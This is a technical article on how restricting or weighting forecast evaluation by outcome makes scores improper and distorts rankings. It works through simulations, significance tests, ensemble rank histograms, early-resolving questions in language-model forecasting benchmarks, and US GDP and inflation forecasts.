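The proof takes three lines. For any report $F$,

$$E_g[w(Y)S_0(F,Y)]=\int w(y)\,g(y)\,S_0(F,y)\,dy$$
$$=c\int f^*(y)\,S_0(F,y)\,dy$$
$$=c\,E_{f^*}[S_0(F,Y)].$$

The constant $c$ is the same for every report. The last expectation is the ordinary expected score if outcomes follow $f^*$ instead of $g$, so the best report is $f^*$ because $S_0$ is proper. If $S_0$ is strictly proper, every other report does worse. This includes the honest report $g$, unless $w$ has the same value for all outcomes that can occur, in which case $f^*$ and $g$ coincide. Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2022), in *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores*,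 give the result for distributions that need not have a density, so it also covers yes/no events and daily rainfall, which is often exactly zero.

The theorem applies even when the evaluator keeps every case. Say the first town's newspaper scores all ten days but counts hot afternoons three times, because heat is what its readers care about. When the true probability of heat is 80%, the best report is now

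$$\frac{3\times0.8}{3\times0.8+0.2}=0.92,$$

and when it is 20%, the best report is 43%. A forecaster who states these figures has an average weighted Brier score of 0.26, against 0.32 for the honest wind forecaster. With every day counted equally, the honest forecaster wins by 0.16 to 0.19.

A restricted score is the limiting case, with a weight of one above the threshold and zero elsewhere. Someone might object that the newspaper in the earlier example threw the mild days away, which is different from giving them a score of zero. The averages do differ, but the ranking does not. If $m$ of the $n$ outcomes pass the threshold, then

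$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1\{y_i>t\}\,S_0(F_i,y_i)=\frac mn\times(\text{restricted score}).$$

Because $m$ depends only on the outcomes, both rivals' restricted scores are multiplied by the same factor. For the ten days in the town, that factor is one half, so the wind forecaster's restricted score falls from 0.16 to 0.08 and the alarmist's stays at zero. As Allen and colleagues point out, evaluators who keep only cases with particular outcomes are therefore using an improper score, even if they don't know about weight functions.

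With this weight, $f^*$ is the true distribution with everything at or below the threshold removed and the rest scaled up to add up to one. In the first town, it gives a 100% chance of heat every day, which is the alarmist's forecast. In the neighbouring town, it puts no probability on temperatures of 30 °C or less. Under the logarithmic score, this lowers the penalty on each selected day by exactly $-\log P(Y>t)$, which is 2.7 on a day with a forecast mean of 24 °C, however hot the afternoon is. The penalty would be infinite on every afternoon that stays at or below 30 °C, but the evaluator never looks at those.

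The truncated distribution is also the ideal forecast for someone who has all of the forecaster's information and knows that the outcome will pass the threshold. An evaluator who selects cases by outcome uses that extra fact, which nobody knew when the forecasts were made, and so gives the best scores to whoever forecast as if they had known it.

For single-number forecasts under squared error, the report $x$ that minimises $E[w(Y)(x-Y)^2]$ is

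$$x^*=\frac{E[w(Y)\,Y]}{E[w(Y)]},$$

as setting the derivative to zero shows. With the threshold weight this becomes $E[Y\mid Y>t]$. In the neighbouring town, the forecaster should therefore report 31.8 °C on a day when the true mean is 24 °C, and 32.6 °C when it is 28 °C. These numbers would be good answers to the question "If it gets above 30, how hot will it be?" Restricted squared error is consistent for that quantity, but the forecaster was asked for the mean. Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, trace the general version for single-number forecasts to Gneiting's paper on point forecasts.

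### A test that favoured fat tails

Economists had already built a significance test on a weighted score of this kind. Amisano and Giacomini (2005), in *Comparing Density Forecasts via Weighted Likelihood Ratio Tests*, wanted to let users compare forecasts with attention to a chosen region of the distribution. They multiplied the logarithmic score by a weight function and tested whether the average of the weighted score differences,

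$$d_t=w(y_t)\,\bigl[\log g_t(y_t)-\log f_t(y_t)\bigr],$$

was zero, much as in a Diebold–Mariano test. They used it to compare density forecasts of US inflation from several versions of the Phillips curve, which relates inflation to unemployment. The best forecasts came from a version that allows the relationship to switch between regimes. The paper appeared in a journal in 2007.

The test is sound with equal weights, but with unequal weights it has the flaw that the theorem describes. The reason is easy to see with the logarithmic score, which a forecaster improves by raising the density where the outcomes fall. Because the density has to add up to one, raising it in one place means lowering it in another, which normally worsens the score there. When the evaluator gives the other places no weight, the forecaster can take probability away from them without worsening the score. As Holzmann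 and Klar put it, the weighted score favours forecasts with more probability in the region of interest than the true distribution has.

Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2008), in *Partial Likelihood-Based Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts in Tails*, compared a standard normal distribution with a Student $t$ distribution that has the same mean and variance but fatter tails, and so gives more probability to extreme values. The $t$ density is higher than the normal density everywhere below about −2.5, so a test that gives weight only to outcomes in that range can never favour the normal distribution, even when the data are normal.

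They confirmed this by simulating 10,000 series of 2,000 normal observations each. Only observations below the threshold of −2.5 count, about 12 per series. In almost every series, the average weighted score favoured the wrong distribution.

The results at other thresholds were erratic. When only outcomes below the threshold were scored, the test was good at identifying the true normal distribution if the threshold lay between −2 and 0 or above 2. Elsewhere it almost never did, and it often found the $t$ distribution significantly better. This happens because the $t$ density is higher than the normal density in the centre and in both tails, but lower in between. The sign of the average score difference therefore depends on how much of each region lies below the threshold. The test chose the wrong distribution more often with 2,000 observations than with 500.

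Selecting moderate outcomes causes the same problem as selecting extreme ones. When Diks and colleagues used weights that kept only a central band of outcomes, as a central bank might if it cared most about inflation close to its target, the test again often favoured the wrong distribution. An evaluator who scores inflation forecasts only for the quarters when inflation stayed near the target will favour forecasters who were too confident that it would stay there.

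Their real-data example used daily returns on the S&P 500 index of US shares from 1980 to March 2008, with 5,115 one-day-ahead forecasts. They compared two models that differed only in the distribution of the random shocks, which was Student $t$ in one and Laplace in the other. The Laplace distribution had fatter tails in most estimation periods. When they gave weight only to large losses, the weighted logarithmic score favoured the Laplace model, but two scores they had designed to stay proper favoured the $t$ model.

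The true distribution of share returns is unknown, so Diks and colleagues needed another way to judge which ranking of the models was right. They used each model's value-at-risk, the loss that, according to the model, should be exceeded on only 5% or 1% of days. Losses exceeded the $t$ model's values on very close to 5% and 1% of days. They exceeded the Laplace model's values considerably less often, and a formal test rejected those values. The Laplace model had therefore overstated the risk, and a bank that chose it because of its weighted score might have paid for more protection than it needed. Diks and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is circumstantial, but it agrees with the theory.

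*Likelihood-based scoring rules for comparing density forecasts in tails* appeared in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 2011. That year Gneiting and Ranjan objected that the weighted likelihood test "can be hedged", a word Brier used for the same practice in 1950.

### What if nobody is gaming the score?

The restricted score can favour the wrong forecast even when no forecaster hedges to exploit the scoring rule. Most forecasters don't know that a newspaper or a researcher will later pick out the extremes, and many forecasts come from models that nobody tuned for such a comparison.

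The theorem is about which report gets the lowest penalty, whatever the forecaster's motives, so it applies even when the selection is unannounced and nobody has a reason to exaggerate. Some forecasts are too high by accident and others too low, and a restricted score penalises the two kinds of error very differently. Suppose that the true mean in the neighbouring town is 24 °C one day, and three models give best estimates of 23, 24 and 25 °C.

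| Forecast | Expected squared error, all outcomes | Expected squared error, outcomes above 30 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 23 °C | 17 | 79 |
| 24 °C | 16 | 63 |
| 25 °C | 17 | 48 |

The two models that are off by one degree, one too warm and the other too cold, are equally good overall. On the selected outcomes, the warm model beats the correct forecast by 15 points and the cold model by 31, though it wasn't designed to do well on them. Similarly, neither model in the S&P 500 comparison was designed to do well on the weighted score.

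Scoring forecasts only on days with a particular outcome can rank honest forecasters in the wrong order, even if none of them is biased. Suppose it rains on eight days in ten. One forecaster knows only this and states 80% every day. Another has a radar and states 100% on half of the days and 60% on the rest. It rains on all of the 100% days and on 60% of the others, so both forecasters give the correct probability for the information they have. Over all days, the radar forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.12 against 0.16. On rainy days alone, the forecaster without a radar scores 0.04. The radar forecaster scores zero on five of every eight rainy days and 0.16 on the other three, which averages 0.06, and so ranks second despite knowing more.

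This last kind of reversal needs a common event. Let $p$ be the probability stated by the less informed of two ideal forecasters and $q$ the probability stated by the better informed one. Over the cases in which the first forecaster says $p$, the better informed one's advantage on the days when the event happened is

$$\frac{E\bigl[(q-p)^2(2-2p-q)\bigr]}{p}.$$

When $p$ is one half or less, this cannot be negative, because $q$ is never above 1. So for rare events, the Brier score on selected cases will not rank an ideal forecaster below another ideal forecaster who knows less. But real forecasts are rarely ideal, and this guarantee no longer holds once one of them is biased towards the selected outcome.

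## What does a significance test show on selected cases, and which selections are safe?

Running a Diebold–Mariano test on only the extreme cases does not protect against the forecaster's dilemma. An evaluator might run one because extreme cases are few, so the extremist's better restricted score could be luck. But the test can only rule out luck as the reason for the difference in scores. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the selection itself causes the difference, so the test result will be significant once there are enough cases.

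### The changed hypothesis

Let $K$ be the set of outcomes that the evaluator keeps, such as all values above 1.64. On the full record, the null hypothesis of the test is $E[d]=0$. On the selected cases it becomes

$$E[d\mid Y\in K]=0 .$$

Either hypothesis can be true while the other is false, because the overall average has two parts:

$$E[d]=P(Y\in K)\,E[d\mid Y\in K]$$
$$+\;P(Y\notin K)\,E[d\mid Y\notin K].$$

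If the evaluator keeps 5% of cases, one forecast can have a large average advantage on them and still only tie overall, because an average advantage one nineteenth as large on the other 95% is enough for its rival to draw level.

With $m$ selected cases, the test statistic is on average about

$$\sqrt m\;\frac{E[d\mid Y\in K]}{\sigma_K},$$

where $\sigma_K$ is the standard deviation of the score differences among those cases. Collecting more data increases $\sqrt m$ and leaves the fraction as it was. If the fraction favours the worse forecast, a longer record makes the wrong verdict more certain.

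### A significant difference between equally good forecasts

In the simulation, the outcome $Y$ is a signal $\mu$ plus noise, and the noise makes up two thirds of the variance. Suppose two forecasters both know the signal. The warm forecaster always reports $\mu+0.5$ and the cool forecaster always reports $\mu-0.5$. Their biases are the same size, so both have an expected squared error of 2/3 + 1/4, or 0.92. The score difference, warm minus cool, is

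$$d=(\mu+\tfrac12-Y)^2-(\mu-\tfrac12-Y)^2$$
$$=2(\mu-Y).$$

If two forecasts are equally good, the difference between their scores averages zero over all cases, and a test at the 5% level will wrongly declare one of them better about 5% of the time.

When the outcome is above 1.64, the signal falls short of it by 1.37 on average, so $d$ averages about −2.75, with a standard deviation of 1.07. Ten such cases give an expected statistic of about −8, far beyond the critical value of −1.96, or −2.26 with the small-sample correction. The test result will almost always be that the warm forecaster is better. The warm forecaster is closer on more than 99% of these cases, because it is closer whenever the outcome is higher than the signal.

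If the evaluator takes ten cases below −1.64 instead, the expected statistic is +8 and the cool forecaster wins. Both forecasters have the same information and each is wrong by a constant half a unit, but someone who ran both tests might conclude that one specialises in highs and the other in lows.

On selected cases, the test can also favor the worse forecast. If a rival forecast adds 0.1 to every perfect forecast, the test needs about 1,000 cases from the full record to have a 50% chance of detecting the bias. But when only outcomes above 1.64 are tested, the biased forecast has an expected lead of nearly eight standard errors after ten cases. A record of about 200 cases would normally contain ten such outcomes.

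### The perfect forecast against the extremist

The extremist adds 2.5, so the score difference between the perfect forecast and the extremist is

$$d=(\mu-Y)^2-(\mu+\tfrac52-Y)^2$$
$$=5(Y-\mu)-6.25 .$$

Over all cases, $d$ averages −6.25 with a standard deviation of 4.08. Over cases above 1.64, it averages 0.61 with a standard deviation of 2.66, so the extremist leads by less than a quarter of a standard deviation per case. This lead is much smaller than the warm forecaster's because a bias of 2.5 is close to 2.75, the limit above which exaggeration no longer helps on the selected cases. The table gives the expected statistics and the chance that the extremist is significantly better in a two-sided 5% test on the selected cases, using the normal approximation.

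| Cases in the record | Cases above 1.64 | Statistic, all cases | Statistic, above 1.64 | Chance of a significant result for the extremist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | −22 | 0.7 | 11% |
| 800 | 40 | −43 | 1.5 | 31% |
| 1,450 | 73 | −58 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 150 | −84 | 2.8 | 80% |
| 10,000 | 500 | −153 | 5.1 | over 99% |

An evaluator who tests only the exceedances has an even chance of finding the extremist significantly better after about 1,400 cases, which contain just over 70 exceedances. Testing on all cases would have shown the extremist to be worse after about ten. With 10,000 cases, as in the simulation, testing only the exceedances is practically certain to produce this wrong result.

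A forecaster who exaggerated less would gain a significant lead over the perfect forecast after fewer exceedances. With a bias of 1.37, which exactly cancels the average shortfall, the expected lead after ten exceedances is four standard errors. A test on a short record can therefore still favour some exaggerators over the perfect forecast, and it fails to favour the others only because a test on so few exceedances has little power.

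### Gaps in the time series

Selection also distorts the variance estimate in the denominator of the test statistic. That estimate allows for correlation between cases a given number of steps apart, but after selection a step no longer has a fixed length. In a list of hot days, for example, two neighbouring entries may be a day apart or eleven months apart.

Ignoring the correlation can make the test statistic too large, because extremes tend to come in spells. Suppose a record contains twelve hot days in three heatwaves of four days each, and the score differences within a heatwave have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of their mean is then 2.5 times what it would be for twelve unrelated days. An evaluator who treats the days as unrelated will get a statistic about 1.6 times as large as it should be.

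The usual argument for including only $k-1$ lags also fails on selected cases. An ideal forecaster's one-day-ahead errors are unrelated from one day to the next, but they may be related among the selected days. When the outcome passes the threshold, the average shortfall depends on how low the forecast was, and neighbouring days often have similar forecasts, so their errors may be similar too.

An evaluator can restore the spacing by keeping every day in the series and setting $d$ to zero on days with other outcomes. If the differences have very heavy tails, Frederiksen and colleagues recommend critical values from subsamples of the series, which are more reliable than those from the normal distribution. These repairs improve the denominator, but the numerator still estimates the wrong average.

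### Conditions known in advance

There are good reasons to look at only part of a record. A central bank may want to know which of two inflation forecasts to trust when unemployment is rising. Economists commonly use a method from Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, for such questions. Its null hypothesis is

$$E[d_t\mid\mathcal A_t]=0\quad\text{for every }t,$$

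where $\mathcal A_t$ is everything known when the forecasters issue their forecasts for time $t$. In the 2003 working paper of the same title, Giacomini and White explain this as meaning that a forecaster cannot predict, from today's knowledge, which of the two forecasts will be more accurate.

Let $h_t$ be any quantity that belongs to $\mathcal A_t$, such as an indicator that equals 1 in summer and 0 otherwise. Under the null hypothesis,

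$$E[h_td_t]=E\bigl[h_t\,E[d_t\mid\mathcal A_t]\bigr]=0 .$$

The first step takes $h_t$ outside the inner expectation, which is possible because $h_t$ is a fixed number once $\mathcal A_t$ is known. The evaluator can therefore choose any such $h$ and test whether $h_td_t$ averages zero. For a single $h$ and forecasts one step ahead, the statistic is

$$T=n\,\frac{\bigl(\frac1n\sum_t h_td_t\bigr)^2}{\frac1n\sum_t(h_td_t)^2},$$

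and a 5% test rejects the hypothesis when $T$ exceeds 3.84.

Suppose that $d$ averages −0.1 on 50 summer days and +0.1 on 50 winter days, with a standard deviation of 0.3 within each season. The Diebold–Mariano statistic is zero because the seasons cancel. If $h$ is the summer indicator, the product $h_td_t$ averages −0.05 and its square averages 0.05, so $T$ is 100 × 0.0025/0.05 = 5. The evaluator can conclude that the first forecast is better in summer and use that knowledge next summer.

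Now let $h$ depend on the outcome. Given $\mathcal A_t$, it is no longer a fixed number and can't move outside the inner expectation. Even when the null hypothesis is true, what remains is

$$E[h_td_t]=E\bigl[\mathrm{Cov}(h_t,d_t\mid\mathcal A_t)\bigr].$$

The same noise that decides whether a case enters the sample also affects the score difference, so this covariance is usually not zero.

For the warm and cool forecasters, the outcomes average $\mu$ for every value of the signal, so $E[d\mid\mu]=0$ and the null hypothesis is exactly true. If the evaluator keeps the cases in which the signal was in its highest 5%, the two forecasters still tie, even though about three in ten of those cases end above 1.64, compared with one in twenty overall. But if the evaluator keeps the cases in which the outcome was above 1.64, the forecasters no longer tie, because $h_td_t$ averages about 0.05 × (−2.75),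 or −0.14.

Giacomini and White suggest using past relative performance or business-cycle indicators as $h$, and their statistic can handle several at once. They warn that the test may miss a difference related to a variable left out of $h$, and that irrelevant variables reduce its power. After a rejection, the evaluator can regress the score differences on $h$ and use today's value of $h$ to choose a forecast for tomorrow. This does not work when cases are selected by outcome, because nobody knows today whether tomorrow's outcome will belong to the sample.

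In *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, Zhu and Timmermann (2020) criticize the method by showing that, under squared error, two different forecasts satisfy its null hypothesis only if the true mean always lies exactly halfway between them. The warm and cool forecasts in the example were built to meet this condition. Forecasts from economic models estimated on recent data generally cannot meet it, because the true mean would have to move with the models' estimation errors.

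They also criticize the variance in $T$, which does not allow for correlation over time because there is none under the null hypothesis. This omission can matter a great deal if an economist uses the test to ask whether two forecasts are equally accurate on average. In one simulation with skewed errors, 100 forecasts and parameters estimated from three observations, a nominal 5% test rejected a true hypothesis of equal average accuracy 26% of the time. A Diebold–Mariano test with a standard correction for correlation still rejected it 20% of the time. A test that compared the averages of the two halves of the sample rejected it 6% of the time.

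This critique weakens the claim that two estimated models are ever exactly equal in every circumstance, but it does not make selection by season or by an earlier indicator misleading. The average score difference on cases selected this way still has a clear meaning. The evaluator should report the size and direction of that difference as well as the test result, and use a variance estimate that allows for correlation.

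### What makes a selection safe

Whether or not any two forecasts are exactly equal, a selection is safe for a comparison if it can't put the best available forecast at a disadvantage. Let $F$ be the ideal forecast for an information set $\mathcal A$, let $G$ be any rival that uses the same information, and let $S$ be a proper score. If $h$ is never negative and belongs to $\mathcal A$, then

$$E[h\,S(F,Y)]=E\bigl[h\,E[S(F,Y)\mid\mathcal A]\bigr]$$
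$$\le E\bigl[h\,E[S(G,Y)\mid\mathcal A]\bigr]=E[h\,S(G,Y)].$$

The inequality holds because the score is proper in each situation the forecaster can distinguish, and $h$ only sets how much each situation counts. The table applies this to common selections.

| Cases kept | Known at issue? | Checking one forecast's calibration | Comparing two forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A season or region | Yes | Safe | Safe |
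| An indicator published before issue | Yes | Safe if the forecaster had it | Safe if both forecasters had it |
| High values of one forecast | Yes | Safe, with care for ensembles | Depends on whose forecast selects |
| Extreme outcomes | No | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Extreme outcomes or extreme forecasts | Only partly | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Large errors | No | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Recessions dated afterwards | No | Unsafe | Unsafe |
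| Long-dated questions already settled | No | Unsafe | Unsafe |

The forecasters must have had the information that the evaluator uses to select cases. Suppose the evaluator in the town with hot and mild afternoons keeps only mornings with a south wind. The almanac forecaster, who doesn't know the wind direction, states 50% and gets a Brier score of 0.25. Someone else who doesn't know it but states 80% every day gets 0.16 on those mornings and 0.34 over all ten days. Scoring only south-wind mornings is fair to forecasters who can see the wind, but among those who can't, it favors anyone whose guess happens to suit the selection.

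Whether a selection is safe depends on the forecast horizon, because the selection can use only information that was available when the forecast was issued. Friday's temperature is a safe basis for selecting forecasts issued on Friday night for Saturday, but not those issued a week earlier. An evaluator who compares both horizons has to use an indicator that was available when the earlier forecast was issued.

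Selecting a season or region can also be a hidden selection by outcome. Selecting summer is safe because the calendar defines it, but selecting the summer of the great heatwave depends on the temperatures. Likewise, an evaluator who scores rainfall forecasts only for the valley that flooded has selected by rainfall, even if the sample description mentions only the valley.

Even when each selection is safe, testing many of them raises the chance of a false finding. With 20 independent subsets and no real difference in any of them, the chance that at least one test is significant at the 5% level is 64%. The evaluator should choose the subsets before looking at the scores or correct for their number. For tests with several indicators, Giacomini and White suggest controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all findings.

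### Selecting by the forecast

Lerch and colleagues recommend selecting cases by forecast instead of by outcome. For example, a calibrated forecaster will still look calibrated on days with forecasts above 35 °C. The evaluator keeps false alarms along with successes, so the forecasts of someone who exaggerates will be too high on average.

Weather centres have to take more care because many of their forecasts are ensembles. A centre runs its model several times from slightly different starting points, and each run gives a possible temperature, called a member. To check the ensemble, an evaluator ranks each observation among the members and counts how often each rank occurs. If the observation behaves like one more draw from the distribution that produced the members, all ranks are equally common and the rank histogram is flat.

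Bellier, Zin and Bontron (2017), in *Sample Stratification in Verification of Ensemble Forecasts of Continuous Scalar Variables*, distinguished between sorting cases by forecast, by observation and by an external criterion. They showed that sorting by observation produces clearly uneven rank histograms even for calibrated forecasts. On the hottest days, for example, the observation tends to rank near the top of the ensemble. They recommended sorting cases by forecast when using the rank histogram, but warned that this can also produce statistical artefacts, and proposed a graphical test to detect them.

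An ensemble with a single member shows how such an artefact can arise. Suppose the member and the observation are independent draws from the same distribution every day. The observation is then lower than the member on half of all days. If the evaluator keeps only the days on which the member is in the upper half of the distribution, the observation is lower on 75% of them. Nothing is wrong with the ensemble; the evaluator has selected days on which the member happened to be drawn high. Sorting by the distribution would not have caused this problem, because the distribution was the same every day. The effect is smaller in larger ensembles, because random variation averages out across the members.

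Bröcker and Bouallègue (2020), in *Stratified rank histograms for ensemble forecast verification under serial dependence*, credit the general result to *Rank histograms of stratified Monte-Carlo ensembles* by Siegert, Bröcker and Kantz (2012). They describe two ways to avoid the artefact. The evaluator can sort by something else known at forecast time, such as earlier observations or a separate high-resolution forecast, or by a single average of the members and the observation.

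The joint average uses the outcome, which normally makes a selection unsafe. It is safe here because the observation counts the same as each ensemble member in the average. In the example with one member, a high average of the two values does not indicate which of them is higher. This method works for checking one ensemble but not for comparing two, because each ensemble would produce its own joint averages and therefore its own set of days.

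Selecting cases by any forecast creates this difficulty for comparisons. Suppose an outcome is the sum of three independent parts, each with a variance of one third. A coastal forecaster knows the first part, an inland forecaster knows the second, and nobody knows the third. Each forecasts the mean outcome given what they know, and each has an expected squared error of 0.67 over all days. On the days with the highest 5% of coastal forecasts, the coastal forecaster's expected squared error is still 0.67, but the inland forecaster's is 1.80. On the days with the highest 5% of inland forecasts, these figures are reversed.

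Both results are correct and could guide a user who sees the two forecasts. When the coastal forecast is very high, it deserves more trust than the inland one. But neither result shows which forecaster is better at forecasting extremes in general, because each wins on the days selected using their own forecast. The same issue comes up with forecast weather records in the dispute over AI weather models.

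Forecasters who know the selection rule can also exploit it. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency with two systems for forecasting mean hourly rainfall. System A is automated and cheap. System B costs more, and its operators can see A's forecast before they issue their own. The agency will shut B down unless B is significantly better than A at forecasting heavy rain. The agency scores the forecasts by squared error and considers several ways of selecting the hours to compare.

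If the agency keeps hours in which either forecast is at least 20 mm, B's operators can add hours to the comparison by raising their forecasts. Suppose A forecasts 5 mm and B's true expectation is 15 mm. An honest forecast of 15 would minimize B's expected squared error, but the hour would be left out. If B's operators report 20 instead, the hour counts, and they can expect to improve B's record despite the worse forecast, because B's expected squared error is 25 above the minimum while A's is 100 above it.

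If only A's forecast selects the hours, B's operators can't influence the sample and should report what they believe. But A's developers can avoid the comparison by never forecasting more than 19.9 mm. Lerch and colleagues are right that sorting by forecast is sound for checking calibration, but that doesn't make it sound for ranking rival forecasts. To rank them, an evaluator should use an outside indicator that neither forecaster controls.

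### Adding the false alarms

Forecasters can still exploit a rule that keeps every case in which the extreme either happened or was forecast, even though the rule includes the false alarms that seem to be missing when cases are selected by outcome alone. In Taggart's example, the extreme is at least 20 mm of rain in an hour. Suppose A forecasts 5 mm and B expects 6 mm. If B reports 20 mm, the hour enters the sample and B will probably score worse than A. If B reports 19.9 mm instead, the hour enters only if at least 20 mm falls, in which case B will look far better than A. If the hour stays dry, it is left out and B's false alarm is not scored.

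The compromise also fails without any such strategy. In the simulation, a rival forecast that adds 0.5 to the perfect forecast has an expected squared error about 0.7 lower than the perfect forecast's on cases where the outcome or either forecast exceeds 1.64. If cases were selected by outcome alone, it would be 1.1 lower. The additional cases reduce the advantage of exaggerating but don't remove it, because forecasts rarely exceed 1.64 and most of the sample still consists of cases with outcomes above 1.64.

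Under this rule, the perfect forecast does easily beat the extremist. The extremist's bias of 2.5 pushes its forecast over the threshold in 93% of all cases, so the sample includes nearly the whole record. The rule catches only gross exaggeration, but an evaluator might take this result as proof that it works in general.

### Large errors and recessions

Selecting by the size of the error also selects by outcome, since nobody knows the error until they know the outcome. A weather centre might review its worst forecasts of the year and find that a rival did better on most of those days. This would happen even if the two were equally good. On the 5% of days with the coastal forecaster's largest errors, the coastal forecaster's mean squared error is 3.72 and the inland forecaster's is 1.43. If the sample is instead the inland forecaster's worst 5% of days, the figures swap.

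Such a review can still be useful for finding faults in a model, but it can't show that the rival is better. Removing large errors as "outliers" is no safer, because the evaluator then leaves out the cases where an overconfident forecaster would have scored worst.

Economists often compare forecasts during recessions. The US committee that dates recessions announced on 1 December 2008 that a recession had begun in December 2007, so a forecaster in early 2008 could not have known that that quarter would belong to the recession sample. The committee also uses the economy's later performance to decide on the dates, so selecting recession quarters selects mostly low outcomes and favours pessimistic forecasters.

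The business-cycle indicator that Giacomini and White suggest is safe to select on if forecasters knew its value when they made their forecasts. Examples are the latest published unemployment rate and the difference between long-term and short-term interest rates on the day of the forecast. The sample will then include some quarters in which a recession looked likely but never came.

### Questions that resolve early

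In forecasting tournaments and tests of language models, the question is often whether something will happen before a distant date. Such a question can resolve yes as soon as the event happens, but it usually can't resolve no until the deadline. If an evaluator scores only the questions that have already resolved, the sample will contain too many events that happened.

Suppose there are 100 questions about whether an event will occur within ten years, and each event has a 3% chance of occurring in any year if it hasn't already. The correct forecast for each question is 26%. After two years, about six of the events will have occurred. On those six questions, the correct forecast has a Brier score of 0.54, while someone who answers 100% to everything has a perfect score of zero. Once all 100 questions have reached their deadline, the expected score is 0.19 for the correct forecast and 0.74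 for answering 100%.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found this selection in existing tests. Researchers often test a language model on past questions whose outcomes they already know. One dataset from 2024 contained questions resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" That question could have resolved by January 2024 only if the answer was yes. They estimated that at least 3.8% of the dataset's questions had resolved early in this way. In another dataset, the resolution date made at least 10% of the questions trivial to forecast.

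A forecaster who knows when the evaluation takes place can deduce the answers. Paleka and colleagues compare this to a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether humanity will find alien life before 2040. The traveller could grade the answer only if it were "yes". Sometimes the deduced answer is "no". A 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100 could not have resolved to "yes" by 2025, because she would have turned 100 in 2026.

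These questions make up only 3.8% of the dataset, but scores on them could differ enough to decide a close comparison. A model that gives such events a 30% chance has a Brier score of 0.49 on each, while a model that deduces the answer scores zero. This alone adds about 0.019 to the first model's average over the whole dataset. A separate problem is that a language model's training text may also contain the answers, which Zhang and Stadie (2026) set out to measure in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*.

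The selection can start earlier, when researchers write the questions. Some use later news reports to generate questions that people could have asked beforehand. News reports mostly cover things that happened, so few of the questions are about events that didn't. Paleka and colleagues found that simple classifiers could correctly answer over 80% of the yes/no questions in one such dataset by using shortcuts. Researchers have tried adding slightly altered questions with the opposite answer, which Paleka and colleagues consider a partial fix. Many of the questions remained so specific that nobody would have asked them before the event.

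For questions that people actually asked in advance, Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping a question only if the evaluator could verify every possible answer by the evaluation date. This usually means waiting for the deadline, even if the event has already happened. Selecting by deadline is as safe as selecting by season, because the deadline was part of the question from the start. The rule leaves fewer questions to score, and those with distant deadlines have to wait.

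## Has selection by outcome changed rankings in economic forecasting?

A study of real economic forecasts can show only that a ranking changes when the evaluator selects cases by outcome. It can't show which forecast is best, as a simulation can, because nobody knows the true distribution of next quarter's economic growth. The reason for distrusting the new ranking has to come from the theory. Lerch and colleagues ran the most direct check of whether rankings of real forecasts change in this way, using forecasts of US growth and inflation.

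### US growth and inflation, 1985 to 2011

The forecasts covered quarterly growth in real gross domestic product (GDP) and quarterly inflation in the GDP price index for the 106 quarters from the first quarter of 1985 to the second quarter of 2011. For each forecast, the models used only the figures available at the time. Statisticians keep revising GDP for years, so Lerch and colleagues used the second published estimate as the outcome.

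They compared fixed and time-varying versions of two models, making four in all. An autoregressive (AR) model forecasts a series from its own recent values. A vector autoregressive (VAR) model forecasts growth, inflation, unemployment and a short-term interest rate together, from recent values of all four. The time-varying versions let the coefficients and the typical size of the shocks change over the years.

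The restricted scores use only quarters with growth below 0.1%, or only quarters with inflation above 0.98% (nearly 4% a year). Each condition keeps about 10% of the record, roughly 11 quarters. The table gives the CRPS over all quarters, the restricted CRPS, and the threshold-weighted CRPS, a proper score that counts only thresholds in the same extreme range but uses every quarter. A horizon of "1" means a forecast for the current quarter, for which no data are out yet, and "4" means a forecast for three quarters later.

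| Series and model | All, 1 | All, 4 | Restricted, 1 | Restricted, 4 | Weighted, 1 | Weighted, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth: AR | 0.330 | 0.359 | 0.654 | 0.870 | 0.062 | 0.068 |
| Growth: time-varying AR | 0.292 | 0.329 | 0.659 | 0.970 | 0.052 | 0.062 |
| Growth: VAR | 0.385 | 0.402 | 0.827 | 0.924 | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| Growth: time-varying VAR | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.798 | 0.978 | 0.059 | 0.080 |
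| Inflation: AR | 0.167 | 0.187 | 0.214 | 0.157 | 0.026 | 0.032 |
| Inflation: time-varying AR | 0.143 | 0.156 | 0.236 | 0.179 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Inflation: VAR | 0.170 | 0.198 | 0.203 | 0.147 | 0.027 | 0.033 |
| Inflation: time-varying VAR | 0.162 | 0.201 | 0.302 | 0.247 | 0.022 | 0.037 |

Over all quarters, the time-varying AR model has the lowest CRPS for both series at both horizons. Diebold–Mariano tests comparing it with the fixed AR model on the CRPS and the logarithmic score gave p-values between 0.00 and 0.06, except for the logarithmic score of growth four quarters ahead (0.37).

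On the selected quarters, the time-varying AR model never ranks first. The fixed AR model ranks first for growth. Lerch and colleagues say it also ranks first for inflation, but the VAR model does better in their own CRPS figures. Over all cases, the VAR model was the worst of the four for current-quarter inflation.

This could happen even if the winning models weren't biased. The fixed models generally had wider prediction intervals than the time-varying ones. The extra width increases the penalty in an ordinary quarter, but it leaves more probability near the outcome when growth collapses. The effect is clearest in the logarithmic score. For forecasts four quarters ahead, the fixed AR model scored 2.01 on the low-growth quarters and the time-varying one scored 3.32, so the fixed model typically gave the outcome almost four times as high a density.

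If the selected quarters are exactly a tenth of the record, the scores on the other nine tenths can be calculated from the published averages. On those other quarters, the time-varying AR model scores about 0.04 better than the fixed one for growth at both horizons, an advantage that its score on the selected quarters does not include.

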